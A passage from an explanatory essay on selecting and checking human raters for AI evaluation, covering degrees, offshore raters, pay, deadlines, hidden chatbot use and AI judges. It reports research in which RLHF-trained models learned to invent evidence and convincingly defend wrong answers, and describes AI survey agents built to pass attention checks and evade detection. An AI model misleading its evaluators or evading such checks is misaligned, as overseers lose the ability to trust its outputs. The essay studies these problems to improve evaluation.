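| Other Prolific workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

All of the raters were women aged 20 to 27. The students scored higher even though the Prolific workers were native English speakers and the students weren't.

Claiming expertise made no visible difference. Hartmann doubts this means linguistics is useless for the task. Prolific offered "English language" and "English literature" as skills, and Hartmann took the first to mean linguistics, but many workers probably read it as being good at English. Prolific had too few women of the right age for Hartmann to require a linguistics degree as well. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of vague, self-reported skill categories, but it is little evidence about people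 whose training has been checked.

The students' lead of about 12 points over the self-described experts is also uncertain, because there were only seven students and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun. If the lead is real, it supports choosing raters by how well they have done similar work, since Hartmann picked the students for their performance in class.

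Hartmann also tried selecting raters by their accuracy. He dropped people who did worse than chance on comments that required looking up the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining group, 18 self-described experts and two students, averaged 78.5%, close to the students' original score. That average is inflated, however, because he reported the same scores he had used to select the group. A fair test would have measured the group on new comments.

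Hartmann's cost comparison has the same problem. The self-described experts cost $40.98 per 100 judgements, or $93.33 if only judgements from those who passed the selection are counted. Careful local recruitment seems cheaper, at $68.75 for the students, but the selection also removed five of the seven students. If their judgements also had to be paid for and discarded, the students would cost about $241 per 100 usable judgements.

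### Capable raters who run out of time

Raters with the right background can still approve wrong answers if they can't check them properly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a model to win human approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly.

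The researchers recruited two groups of raters. For questions about long passages, they hired 45 native English speakers on the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a practice round. For computer programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, and kept ten. They removed people who agreed blindly with the model, were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT, and they paid more for correct judgements.

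They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and ten minutes to judge a program. Wen and colleagues measured how often the raters accepted an output that was actually wrong:

| Material and training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, model trained on ratings of the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
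| Programs, model trained to pass simple checks like the raters' own | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The models learned to quote or invent evidence for wrong answers and to argue for them more consistently. In the first row's experiment, the raters' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers.

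Even a competent rater could mistake an incorrect program for a correct one. One rater wrote four small tests for a program and, when it passed them all, was completely confident that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The trained model's programs also tended to be harder to read than the untrained model's, and raters who couldn't follow a program's logic had to rely on small tests like those four.

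For the passages, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers. They may have been no better educated than those who fell short of that standard, but they had more time, there were several of them per question, and they saw no model output aimed at persuading them. This suggests that an evaluator worried about convincing errors should consider giving raters more time before looking for raters with more impressive degrees.

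It's only a suggestion, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability, and they list the lack of an ability comparison as a limitation. Raters with deeper expertise might have been harder to mislead. The models were also small by current standards, and today's models may make fewer errors but produce more convincing arguments for them. The experiment does show that a screened group with relevant skills can fail badly, and that its failure rate can rise when developers train a model on judgements like the group's.

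### What a degree requirement can still do

A degree requirement can screen for literacy, which is useful when rating tasks involve long, difficult texts. Pei and Jurgens' results suggest that graduates read a little more accurately on average. Asking about degrees is also quick, though Hartmann's experience with self-described experts suggests that the answers need checking.

Some researchers use a degree as a first filter and then test people on the task. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), crowdworkers identified how two pieces of text were related, for example whether one gave a reason for the other. The researchers accepted only native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, then gave them a trial task with immediate feedback. Only those who got at least half of it right could continue. The researchers kept monitoring the work afterwards,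 so they evidently didn't consider a degree sufficient.

A made-up example shows how much each filter might contribute. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants have degrees, and that 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others could do the job well. Suppose also that a short test passes 90% of capable applicants and 20% of the rest:

| Filter | Applicants accepted | Share who are capable | Capable applicants turned away |
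|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| Degree only | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| Test only | 550 | 82% | 50 |
| Degree, then test | 310 | 87% | 230 |

Here the test improves the panel far more than the degree requirement does. Adding the requirement to the test makes the panel slightly better and halves the number of people to test, but turns away nearly half of the capable applicants. That may be worthwhile if testing is expensive and applicants are plentiful. It is less worthwhile if the evaluator needs raters who resemble the users, since graduates may also have different opinions, as they did about polite emails.

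A degree is more useful for choosing raters when there is no test, either because no one has written an answer key for a new subject or because there are too few items to spare any for screening. A degree in the subject is then reasonable evidence that a rater knows it, but a degree in just any subject is weak evidence of anything beyond careful reading. If some raters without the required degree work on the same items, and experts later settle the correct answers to a sample of them, the evaluator can compare the two groups' accuracy and drop the requirement if it makes no difference.

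## Does it matter where raters live and how they are employed?

A US company that moves its rating work from Ohio to Manila changes several things at once. The new raters may know less English, or less about American life, and they probably earn less. Their employer may give them less time and training. Any of these differences could make the ratings worse, and most could be fixed without keeping the work in Ohio. If the company recruits online, some of its "American" raters may already live abroad and be lying about it.

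### People in different countries on the same task

Some evidence supports the claim that offshore raters are worse. In a 2011 experiment on Mechanical Turk, workers did a content-analysis task, in which they described material by answering set questions about it. Workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every incentive scheme tested.

That task is close to rating, so the result deserves some weight. But weaker English, unfamiliar material or differences in who signs up in each country could produce such a gap. Poor schooling is a less likely explanation. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?*, an early study of Mechanical Turk's changing workforce, found that a significant number of the platform's Indian workers were young and well educated.

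Pavlick, Post and colleagues (2014), in *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, tested language skill more directly. They had 5,281 workers translate words into English from 100 languages, at 15 cents for ten words. Two of the ten were control items with known translations. The researchers also used internet addresses to work out where people were, so they could compare workers living where a language is spoken with workers living elsewhere. The table shows the average share of control words each group got right for six of the languages, with the number of workers in brackets:

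| Language | Living where it is spoken | Living elsewhere | Where most of the second group lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 82% (91) | 77% (41) | India |
| Italian | 86% (90) | 80% (42) | India |
| Spanish | 81% (191) | 84% (18) | India |
| Arabic | 74% (60) | 60% (45) | United States and India |
| Irish | 74% (54) | 71% (47) | India |
| Amharic | 14% (16) | 1% (99) | India |

The published table compares workers inside and outside the right region for 19 languages. Those inside the region did better in 12, but only the gaps for Arabic, Amharic and Tamil were significant at the 5% level, and the Tamil comparison included just two people from outside the region.

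These differences don't match an American company's division between onshore and offshore workers. The better Arabic translators lived mostly in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the worse ones most often lived in the United States. Telugu translators, nearly all of them in India, got 80% of the control words right, but Amharic translators outside the region where the language is spoken, also mostly in India, got 1%. Presumably the Amharic group didn't know the language and took the task for the money, which Pavlick and colleagues say is common on the platform.

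The Irish figures are implausibly high. Very few people in India speak Irish, yet workers living there and in other unlikely places nearly matched workers in Ireland, the United States and Britain. The researchers suspect that workers used online translation tools, even after removing the 500 whose answers most closely matched Google Translate's. If so, the German and Italian figures for workers in India may be inflated too. The researchers recommend restricting tasks to countries where people speak the language, and testing workers instead of relying on what they say about themselves. The restriction mainly guards against cheating, but for Arabic it would have excluded workers in the United States.

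Translating single words is also easier than rating a chatbot's tone. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), raters in India and Nigeria read 100 sets of three short stories, some written by people and some by AI models. For each set, one rater in each country decided which of two stories had a plot closer to the third's.

The Indian and Nigerian judgements matched on 86 of the 100 sets. Guessing would produce a match about half the time, so kappa is roughly 0.72. Nationality, individual taste and carelessness together can account for only 14 disagreements. Agreement was lowest, at 73% to 76%, when the two candidate stories came from different models and neither model had written the third story. The raters probably had the least evidence to judge from in those cases.

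No second Indian or Nigerian rater judged the same sets, so it's unclear whether two people from the same country would have agreed more often. There were also no American or European raters. Comparing plots takes little local knowledge. Still, the result is good evidence that raters in lower-wage countries can do careful reading consistently.

### Raters who hide where they live

In the summer of 2018, researchers using Mechanical Turk started to see nonsensical answers in surveys open only to people in the United States. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the problem to people abroad who used rented servers to hide their location, rather than to the bots that many had suspected.

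Kennedy and colleagues ran two surveys with built-in quality checks. For example, respondents gave their year of birth early on and their age at the end, named their city and state, and described what the survey had asked them to do. The table shows how many failed at least one check:

| Respondent's connection | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States, location not hidden | 2.8% | 8.6% |
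| Location hidden | 23.9% | 48.2% |
| Visibly outside the United States | 32.0% | 31.9% |

(The second survey's figures leave out people whom the researchers had already removed for failing two attention checks.)

The surveys didn't admit foreign respondents, so this isn't evidence that foreign raters in general are careless. Suppose a platform has 1,000 honest workers in India and 50 who are willing to lie about where they live. A survey for Americans would get its Indian respondents only from the 50. If a third of them then fail a quality check, the researchers have learned about people who lie to get into surveys, but not about the other 1,000. Kennedy and colleagues themselves say that international respondents aren't necessarily less attentive than Americans.

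Some of the checks also tested how well people could keep up a false location. Someone in Caracas posing as a Texan may stumble over which city to name, while an honest Venezuelan in a survey open to Venezuelans would have no such difficulty. Kennedy and colleagues also found that respondents' political ideology matched their party much less closely among location-hiders and foreign respondents (a correlation of 0.30 to 0.45) than among valid Americans (about 0.85). The weaker match shows a lack of American political attachments, which even an honest and attentive foreigner would not have.

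The two groups that looked foreign also included some Americans, because some Americans hide their location for privacy and others take surveys while travelling. But in an outside test, slightly over half of the people who hid their location called a pictured eggplant a "brinjal", the Indian English word, which suggests that many of them were Indian. In Kennedy and colleagues' earlier surveys, Venezuelans were the largest foreign group among people who hadn't hidden their location, at about 18%.

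In the first survey, respondents with false locations weakened the measured effect but didn't change the experiment's main conclusions. The experiment tested how strongly people reacted to differences between short descriptions of a person. Respondents with foreign or hidden locations, who made up 17% of the sample, reacted only about 28% as strongly as the rest. The full sample should therefore react about 88% as strongly as valid respondents alone (0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.28), and the actual figure was 87%. An evaluator comparing two chatbots with such a panel might see a real difference shrink by about an eighth, which would matter if the chatbots performed similarly.

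Evaluators can block many of these people. In a later survey, Kennedy and colleagues checked each respondent's internet address at the start and turned away 85 of 406. Only one complained. Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, also blame foreign workers rather than bots, and report good data after blocking suspicious servers. They write for CloudResearch, which sells blocking tools, so Kennedy's test is more independent.

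Bad samples can give a whole platform an undeserved bad reputation. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, discuss a study in which researchers accepted only 14 of 529 Mechanical Turk respondents (2.6%) as "human beings". Others repeated the percentage as if it described Mechanical Turk in general, although the researchers had said that it wasn't an assessment of all the platform's data.

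In their first survey, Kennedy and colleagues also asked four questions about American politics and told people not to look up the answers. Valid respondents got 2.7 right on average in 30 seconds. The visibly foreign respondents got 2.76 right but took 81 seconds, presumably because many of them lacked the local knowledge and looked up the answers.

A conscientious rater should look up facts she doesn't know. A rater in Manila who has never voted in Texas can check whether a chatbot gave the right registration deadline. She needs more time than a Texan who already knows it, so a short time limit may penalise offshore raters more. Looking things up helps less when a response contains an insult that only locals recognise.

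### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

Where raters live might also affect which writing style they reward. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using chatbots to write them. One explanation for the chatbots' vocabulary is that AI companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common. These raters would have preferred answers in the kind of English they knew, and training on their preferences would have made the models overuse its vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, attribute this hypothesis to a 2024 article by the journalist Alex Hern.

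Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had spiked in biomedical abstracts without an obvious scientific reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They then searched the International Corpus of English, which holds samples of English from different countries, and found no sign that these words were especially common in any one variety. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because most of the samples contain about a million words. A word used five times per million would appear about five times in such a sample, which is too few to show reliably whether one country uses it twice as often as another.

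The idea that human feedback plays some role has better support. Juzek and Ward compared the base version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available language model, with a chat version that Meta had trained further, partly on human preferences. They measured how unpredictable human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to each version. The two were about equally unpredictable to the base version (1.62 and 1.63 on their measure), but ChatGPT's text was clearly more predictable to the chat version (0.89, against 1.05 for the human text). So something in the later training moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. It could have been the raters' preferences, but Meta had also trained the chat version on sample dialogues.

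They also asked people online to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. The results were inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of the word "delve" at the start of an abstract.

For a follow-up experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first found words that a newer Llama model used much more after the later training, such as "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the model write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, with many of these words in one abstract and few in the other.

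To approximate the people who rate for AI companies, the researchers recruited 400 participants on Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, skipped most of the task or answered impossibly fast, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

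That preference is very slight, though statistically significant. Juzek and Ward argue that training on huge numbers of such choices can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If they are right, a bias too small to notice in any one rater could still shape a model used by millions of people.

But the experiment doesn't show that the preference is distinctively African, because it had no American or British participants, who might have chosen the same abstracts just as often. Perhaps anyone choosing between two similar abstracts leans towards the one that sounds more sophisticated. The participants also never saw the word "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing the best-known AI words to avoid the backlash against those words.

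It is also uncertain who ChatGPT's raters were. The largest groups in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters were Filipino and Bangladeshi, but the survey had only 19 respondents and concerned an earlier model. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to have Nigerian and American raters judge the same pairs of texts, and to know how many of each OpenAI had hired. If Nigerians did like "delve" more, that would be a legitimate difference in taste, like those between panels from different countries.

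### Pay

Even if offshore raters are just as capable, lower pay could make their ratings worse. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* (Andersen and Lau, 2018) describes two ways this could happen. Different pay rates may attract different people, and people who feel underpaid may be less attentive.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, studied Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India. Litman writes in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* that the study found pay didn't affect the internal reliability of survey answers (how well a person's answers to related questions fit together) in either country. He also reports, from a separate look at 30 Mechanical Turk studies, that low pay made workers more likely to abandon a task and spend less time on their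 answers.

Some readers of the 2015 study drew a different conclusion. In posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks discussion of research, several reported that pay did affect quality once it was close to the minimum wage. Both accounts could be right if moving from one very low rate to another makes little difference but paying a reasonable wage does.

When people rate AI responses, the time they spend may matter more than internal reliability. People can answer a personality questionnaire consistently without much thought because they already know the answers. A rater who spends less time on a chatbot's medical advice has fewer chances to find any errors, so may be consistently too generous.

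### Deadlines, training and changing rules

Some onshore raters also have bad working conditions. In September 2025, the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal into raters who work for Google through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts it in full. The firm had roughly 2,000 specialised raters, most of whom lived in the United States. The early hires were mainly teachers, along with writers and some people with master's degrees or doctorates. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for specialised raters.

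Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers. One said that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15 within six months, though she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, had ten minutes per task. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer in North Carolina, started with less than a week's training. She was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but a supervisor later told her to just get the numbers done. One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in the subject.

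Halving the time limit can cut checking time by more than half. Suppose a rater has to compare two 500-word answers and reads 250 words a minute. Reading takes four minutes, which leaves 26 minutes for checking under a 30-minute limit and 11 under a 15-minute limit. If the answers contain 20 factual claims between them, the time for each claim falls from 78 seconds to 33.

Time pressure could also lead raters with the same deadline to make the same error in the chatbot's favour, because those who run out of time to check a plausible claim will probably accept it.

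Another worker told the Guardian that guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently. Raters who disagreed met to reach a consensus, and in her experience the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli, whom Bansal interviewed, also warned that people with more cultural capital or motivation could sway the group.

Such meetings can make agreement figures meaningless. If two raters initially agree on 80% of answers and one always gives in on the rest, the final record will show 100% agreement even though they resolved none of their differences. The English teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study also discussed their disagreements, but they could leave them unresolved and did so for a fifth of the stories.

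In April 2025, raters also received new safety rules, under which a model could repeat hate speech, explicit material or lies if the user had supplied them. Google told the Guardian that its policies on hate speech hadn't changed. The distinction may be reasonable, since a chatbot that translates a threatening letter has to repeat the threat, but it affects the score. Suppose 40 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers contain slurs, and 30 of those only repeat the user's words. The same raters would score the same answers as 96% safe under the old rule and 99% safe under the new one.

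*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a larger study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, found similar complaints in a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, less than the $19.50 that Thennal D K and Hatzel paid raters in India and Nigeria. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

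Both accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. The union wants better conditions for these workers, and its survey may reach dissatisfied workers more easily than contented ones. The raters who spoke to the Guardian had grievances against their employer. Casilli studies this workforce and, a month earlier, had publicly urged the newspaper to investigate it. Google also has an interest in the public trusting its products, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

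Still, the workers are well placed to know what their deadlines were, and the Guardian saw a copy of the April document. Workers may also notice problems that researchers overlook. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), which combined a literature review with a survey of crowdworkers, found that workers' preferences often contradict common beliefs among researchers about how to run such projects.

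The effect on ratings is much less certain. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems. That's plausible, but a survey of workers' experiences can't establish it, and neither can the Guardian's interviews. Neither project compared ratings made under short and long deadlines, or with and without proper training. Raters on a tight schedule may still catch the errors that matter most, or they may miss many more than they realise.

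An outsourcing firm could test fairly cheaply whether raters catch more errors when they have more time. It could hide a few hundred answers with known errors in the normal workload, randomly give raters 15 or 30 minutes for each, and count how many errors they catch. Running the same trial at its offices in Texas and Manila would also show whether any gap between the two sites remains when all raters have the same training, rubric and time.

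## AI use by raters, and AI judges in place of raters

A rater with 15 minutes to check 500 words could paste them into a chatbot and submit its answer. If nobody notices, the evaluator records an AI's judgement as a person's. Other evaluators openly replace raters with an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs. Either can happen whether the evaluator wanted experts, a crowd or a representative panel.

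### Raters who secretly use chatbots

OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors to improve its models, including people who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published in September by the news site 404 Media, that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One told him that people did this "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors he interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it catches.

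The report shows that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, so even many dismissals could be a small share of the workforce, and firms can only dismiss the people they catch. Staff who check contractors' work were told in an internal document not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. They were also told not to explain their suspicions to contractors, who could then hide the signs more easily.

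Some contractors already know how to hide their AI use. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays interviews from New Scientist with AI trainers, including "Alice", who told her chatbot to avoid the usual signs and said that only careless people get caught. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. "Carol" first had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, which may have improved it, but ended up running everything through one.

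Hidden AI use can undo the benefit of having several raters. If five physicians judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and each is independently right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. If two of them submit the verdict of the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 90%. If three do so, their votes always decide the result, and accuracy is 80%. The five would agree more often, so the usual reliability statistics would improve even though accuracy had fallen.

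If five physicians relied on AI to rate the answers, a certificate listing them as the raters would still be accurate, but their medical training would no longer explain the result. The problem is worse if they consult the system they are rating, or a closely related one, because the system is then partly grading itself.

The chatbot might be more accurate than the physicians, in which case copying its answers would improve the ratings. But an evaluator who wanted a chatbot's ratings could have bought them directly for much less and disclosed their source.

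*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of hidden AI use. In June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal into about 100 words. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from summaries people wrote for a 2019 study, and it was right 99% of the time in testing. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) when the threshold for that label was raised to 98% probability. The workers' keystrokes fit these labels, as the classifier labelled all five summaries with no pasted text as human.

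With only 46 summaries, even the lower estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%. Veselovsky and colleagues also deliberately chose a task that was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Raters may be less tempted to use one, because giving a score takes less effort than writing a summary, although reading two long answers carefully is laborious too. Their detection method doesn't work on scores, because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no writing style for a classifier to recognise.

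### What checks on raters can establish

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI survey-taker could pass attention checks. The survey-taker used OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words, which gave it an invented age, education, income and home state. The software imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It attempted each of 20 attention checks 300 times and passed all but 10 of the 6,000 attempts (99.8%). When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

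The software could also imitate different levels of education. It got 95.5% of US state capitals right when given a postgraduate identity, compared with 30.0% when given the identity of someone who hadn't finished high school. A short knowledge quiz is therefore poor protection against someone who invents a degree and has an AI do the work. Control items have a similar weakness, since they test for right answers and an AI may answer them correctly.

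Westwood showed that an AI could pass, but not how many survey-takers are AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to 893 respondents on seven online platforms. They then selected five tests that almost everyone they had met in person passed and that AI agents often failed. One looked for unnaturally fast or regular typing. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or set tasks that are easy for an AI and very hard for a person. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five:

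| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from that of people tested in person. Mechanical Turk's failure rate was far higher than the rest, though the platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. A failed test doesn't prove that an AI took the survey, because people who look up answers and paste them in can also fail.

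A study funded by Prolific also suggests that AI survey-takers are rare outside Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he overstates the threat, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The seven-platform comparison, by university researchers, also found a low rate on Prolific, so the finding doesn't depend only on Prolific's tool.

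Their tests caught every agent whose designers didn't know what the tests were, as well as every agent that ran unaided on an improved version of Westwood's prompt. One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, so it would have lost money on a survey that paid $1. A similar agent could be profitable on expert work, since 22.5 minutes of rating would pay about $28 to $75 at Mercor's advertised rates of $75 to $200 an hour.

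The bigger gap in this evidence concerns real participants who get help from a chatbot. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss these people, and a third of the surveys that OpenAI's Atlas agent completed with human assistance escaped detection. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied text, pasted it or did both on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have been moving their own text around, but a platform with hardly any fully automated respondents could still have many who consult a chatbot.

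Ratings are harder to check for AI use than survey answers because the rater may only have to click. She can photograph a chatbot's answer, ask another chatbot about it on her phone and click "safe", without typing or pasting anything on the computer that her employer monitors. An evaluator can confirm her identity and medical degree, and screenshots may show that she opened the answer, but none of this shows that the judgement was hers. Supervising raters in a room without other devices would provide much stronger evidence. Calling some of them at short notice to ask them to explain recent ratings would be cheaper, although a rater could also prepare for that.

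A rating can be bad even when there is proof that a person made it. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the AI models. Control items would help catch this, since a saboteur should fail them much more often than an honest rater.

### Models, doctoral students and a crowd on the same texts

Some researchers argue for openly replacing human raters with AI. The study of political texts by Nakamura and colleagues, which also compared graduates with non-graduates, mainly tested whether AI models could classify the texts. The researchers took 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts from each study's source material. Each text needed a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether it was about taxes or used moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students, each classified the texts without discussing them.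 Thirteen AI models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same written rules.

The students often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 when they judged whether a text contained negative campaigning, but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. The researchers divided the studies into two groups of seven by how well the students had agreed, then calculated how well each model agreed with the students:

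| | Students with one another | Models with students (all except Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. They also had trouble with the same texts as the students. In the first group of studies, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or rules, so evaluators shouldn't automatically count them as the model's mistakes.

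The 165 crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did in both groups of studies. Each worker had 20 texts, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. Because these texts were extremes, the results don't show how the workers would do on an ordinary sample. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage workers from using AI.

Clearer rules had raised agreement among crowdworkers on one of the studies. With the same rules, the students' alpha also rose, from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to follow.

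Some of the students' improvement may have come from practice, because they classified the same texts again, using rules their own team had rewritten. But practice can't explain why the crowdworkers improved, since different workers used each version of the rules, or why the models did, assuming each model started afresh. The clearer rules therefore probably did help, and hiring better raters or replacing them with AI is a poor way to fix a vague rubric.

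The comparison with the students may make the models look better than they are. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The models would then have had a higher standard to meet. The rules may also suit a model better than a crowdworker, because the researchers drafted them with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, and followed a template based on advice for writing AI prompts.

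The three researchers compared their labels with those of the original coders in three studies and with those of outside specialists in two others. They found no systematic evidence that they disagreed more with the coders and specialists than with one another, which makes it less likely that they shared an unusual reading of the rules.

Research on classifying political documents concludes that, on quality alone, there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models. That is reasonable for this kind of classification, but the documents were not AI outputs. An AI judge may be no more accurate on a topic than the chatbot whose answer it rates. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the judge will approve the mistake. Two models from the same developer may be especially likely to share such errors.

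### Testing an AI judge against human raters

An evaluator can test an AI judge on a sample of the work before relying on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The procedure checks whether the AI represents the group of raters at least as well as one of its members does, after allowing for the AI's lower cost.

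First, the evaluator sets one rater aside, say Ana, leaving Ben and Carla. For each item, the evaluator checks whether Ana's label or the AI's is closer to Ben's and Carla's labels, and counts a tie in favour of both. Suppose that over 100 chatbot answers, the AI is closer on 16, Ana is closer on 14 and they tie on 70. The AI then scores 86% and Ana scores 84%.

Next, the evaluator subtracts a margin from Ana's score, because a cheap judge may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. With a margin of 10 points, the AI has to score above 74%. A statistical test then checks whether the AI's lead over 74% could easily be due to chance. Here that is unlikely, so the AI wins against Ana. If the AI had been closer on only 10 answers and Ana on 20, the AI would have scored 80% and Ana 90%. The AI would then only have equalled Ana's score minus the margin, which isn't enough to win.

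The evaluator then puts Ana back and repeats the comparison with Ben set aside, and again with Carla set aside. The statistical test corrects for making several comparisons. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. Averaging its scores across the comparisons gives a second measure, the average advantage probability, which estimates how often the AI does as well as or better than a randomly chosen rater. Evaluators can use this measure to choose between AI judges.

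Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure on ten datasets, with raters who ranged from crowdworkers to experts. They tested six models with four kinds of prompt. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. That's a fairly easy standard, since it allows up to 24 attempts per dataset. But the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are old by now, and current ones might pass more often.

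### Whose labels an AI judge has to match

Passing the test shows that an AI judge fits in with a particular group of raters. To see how much depends on the group, imagine 100 chatbot answers about medicines, of which 20 contain a dangerous dose. Three crowdworkers miss all 20 errors, while three pharmacists catch them all, and everyone accepts the other 80 answers. The evaluator is choosing between two AI judges, one that misses all the errors and one that catches them, and uses the same 10-point margin:

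| Raters who supplied the labels | AI judge that misses the errors | AI judge that catches the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three crowdworkers | Passes | Fails |
| Three pharmacists | Fails | Passes |

Compared with the crowdworkers, the careful judge ties with each person on 80 answers and loses on 20. It scores 80% and each person scores 100%, so the judge fails even with the margin. The evaluator who used crowdworkers would reject the better judge and might use the other one on a million answers.

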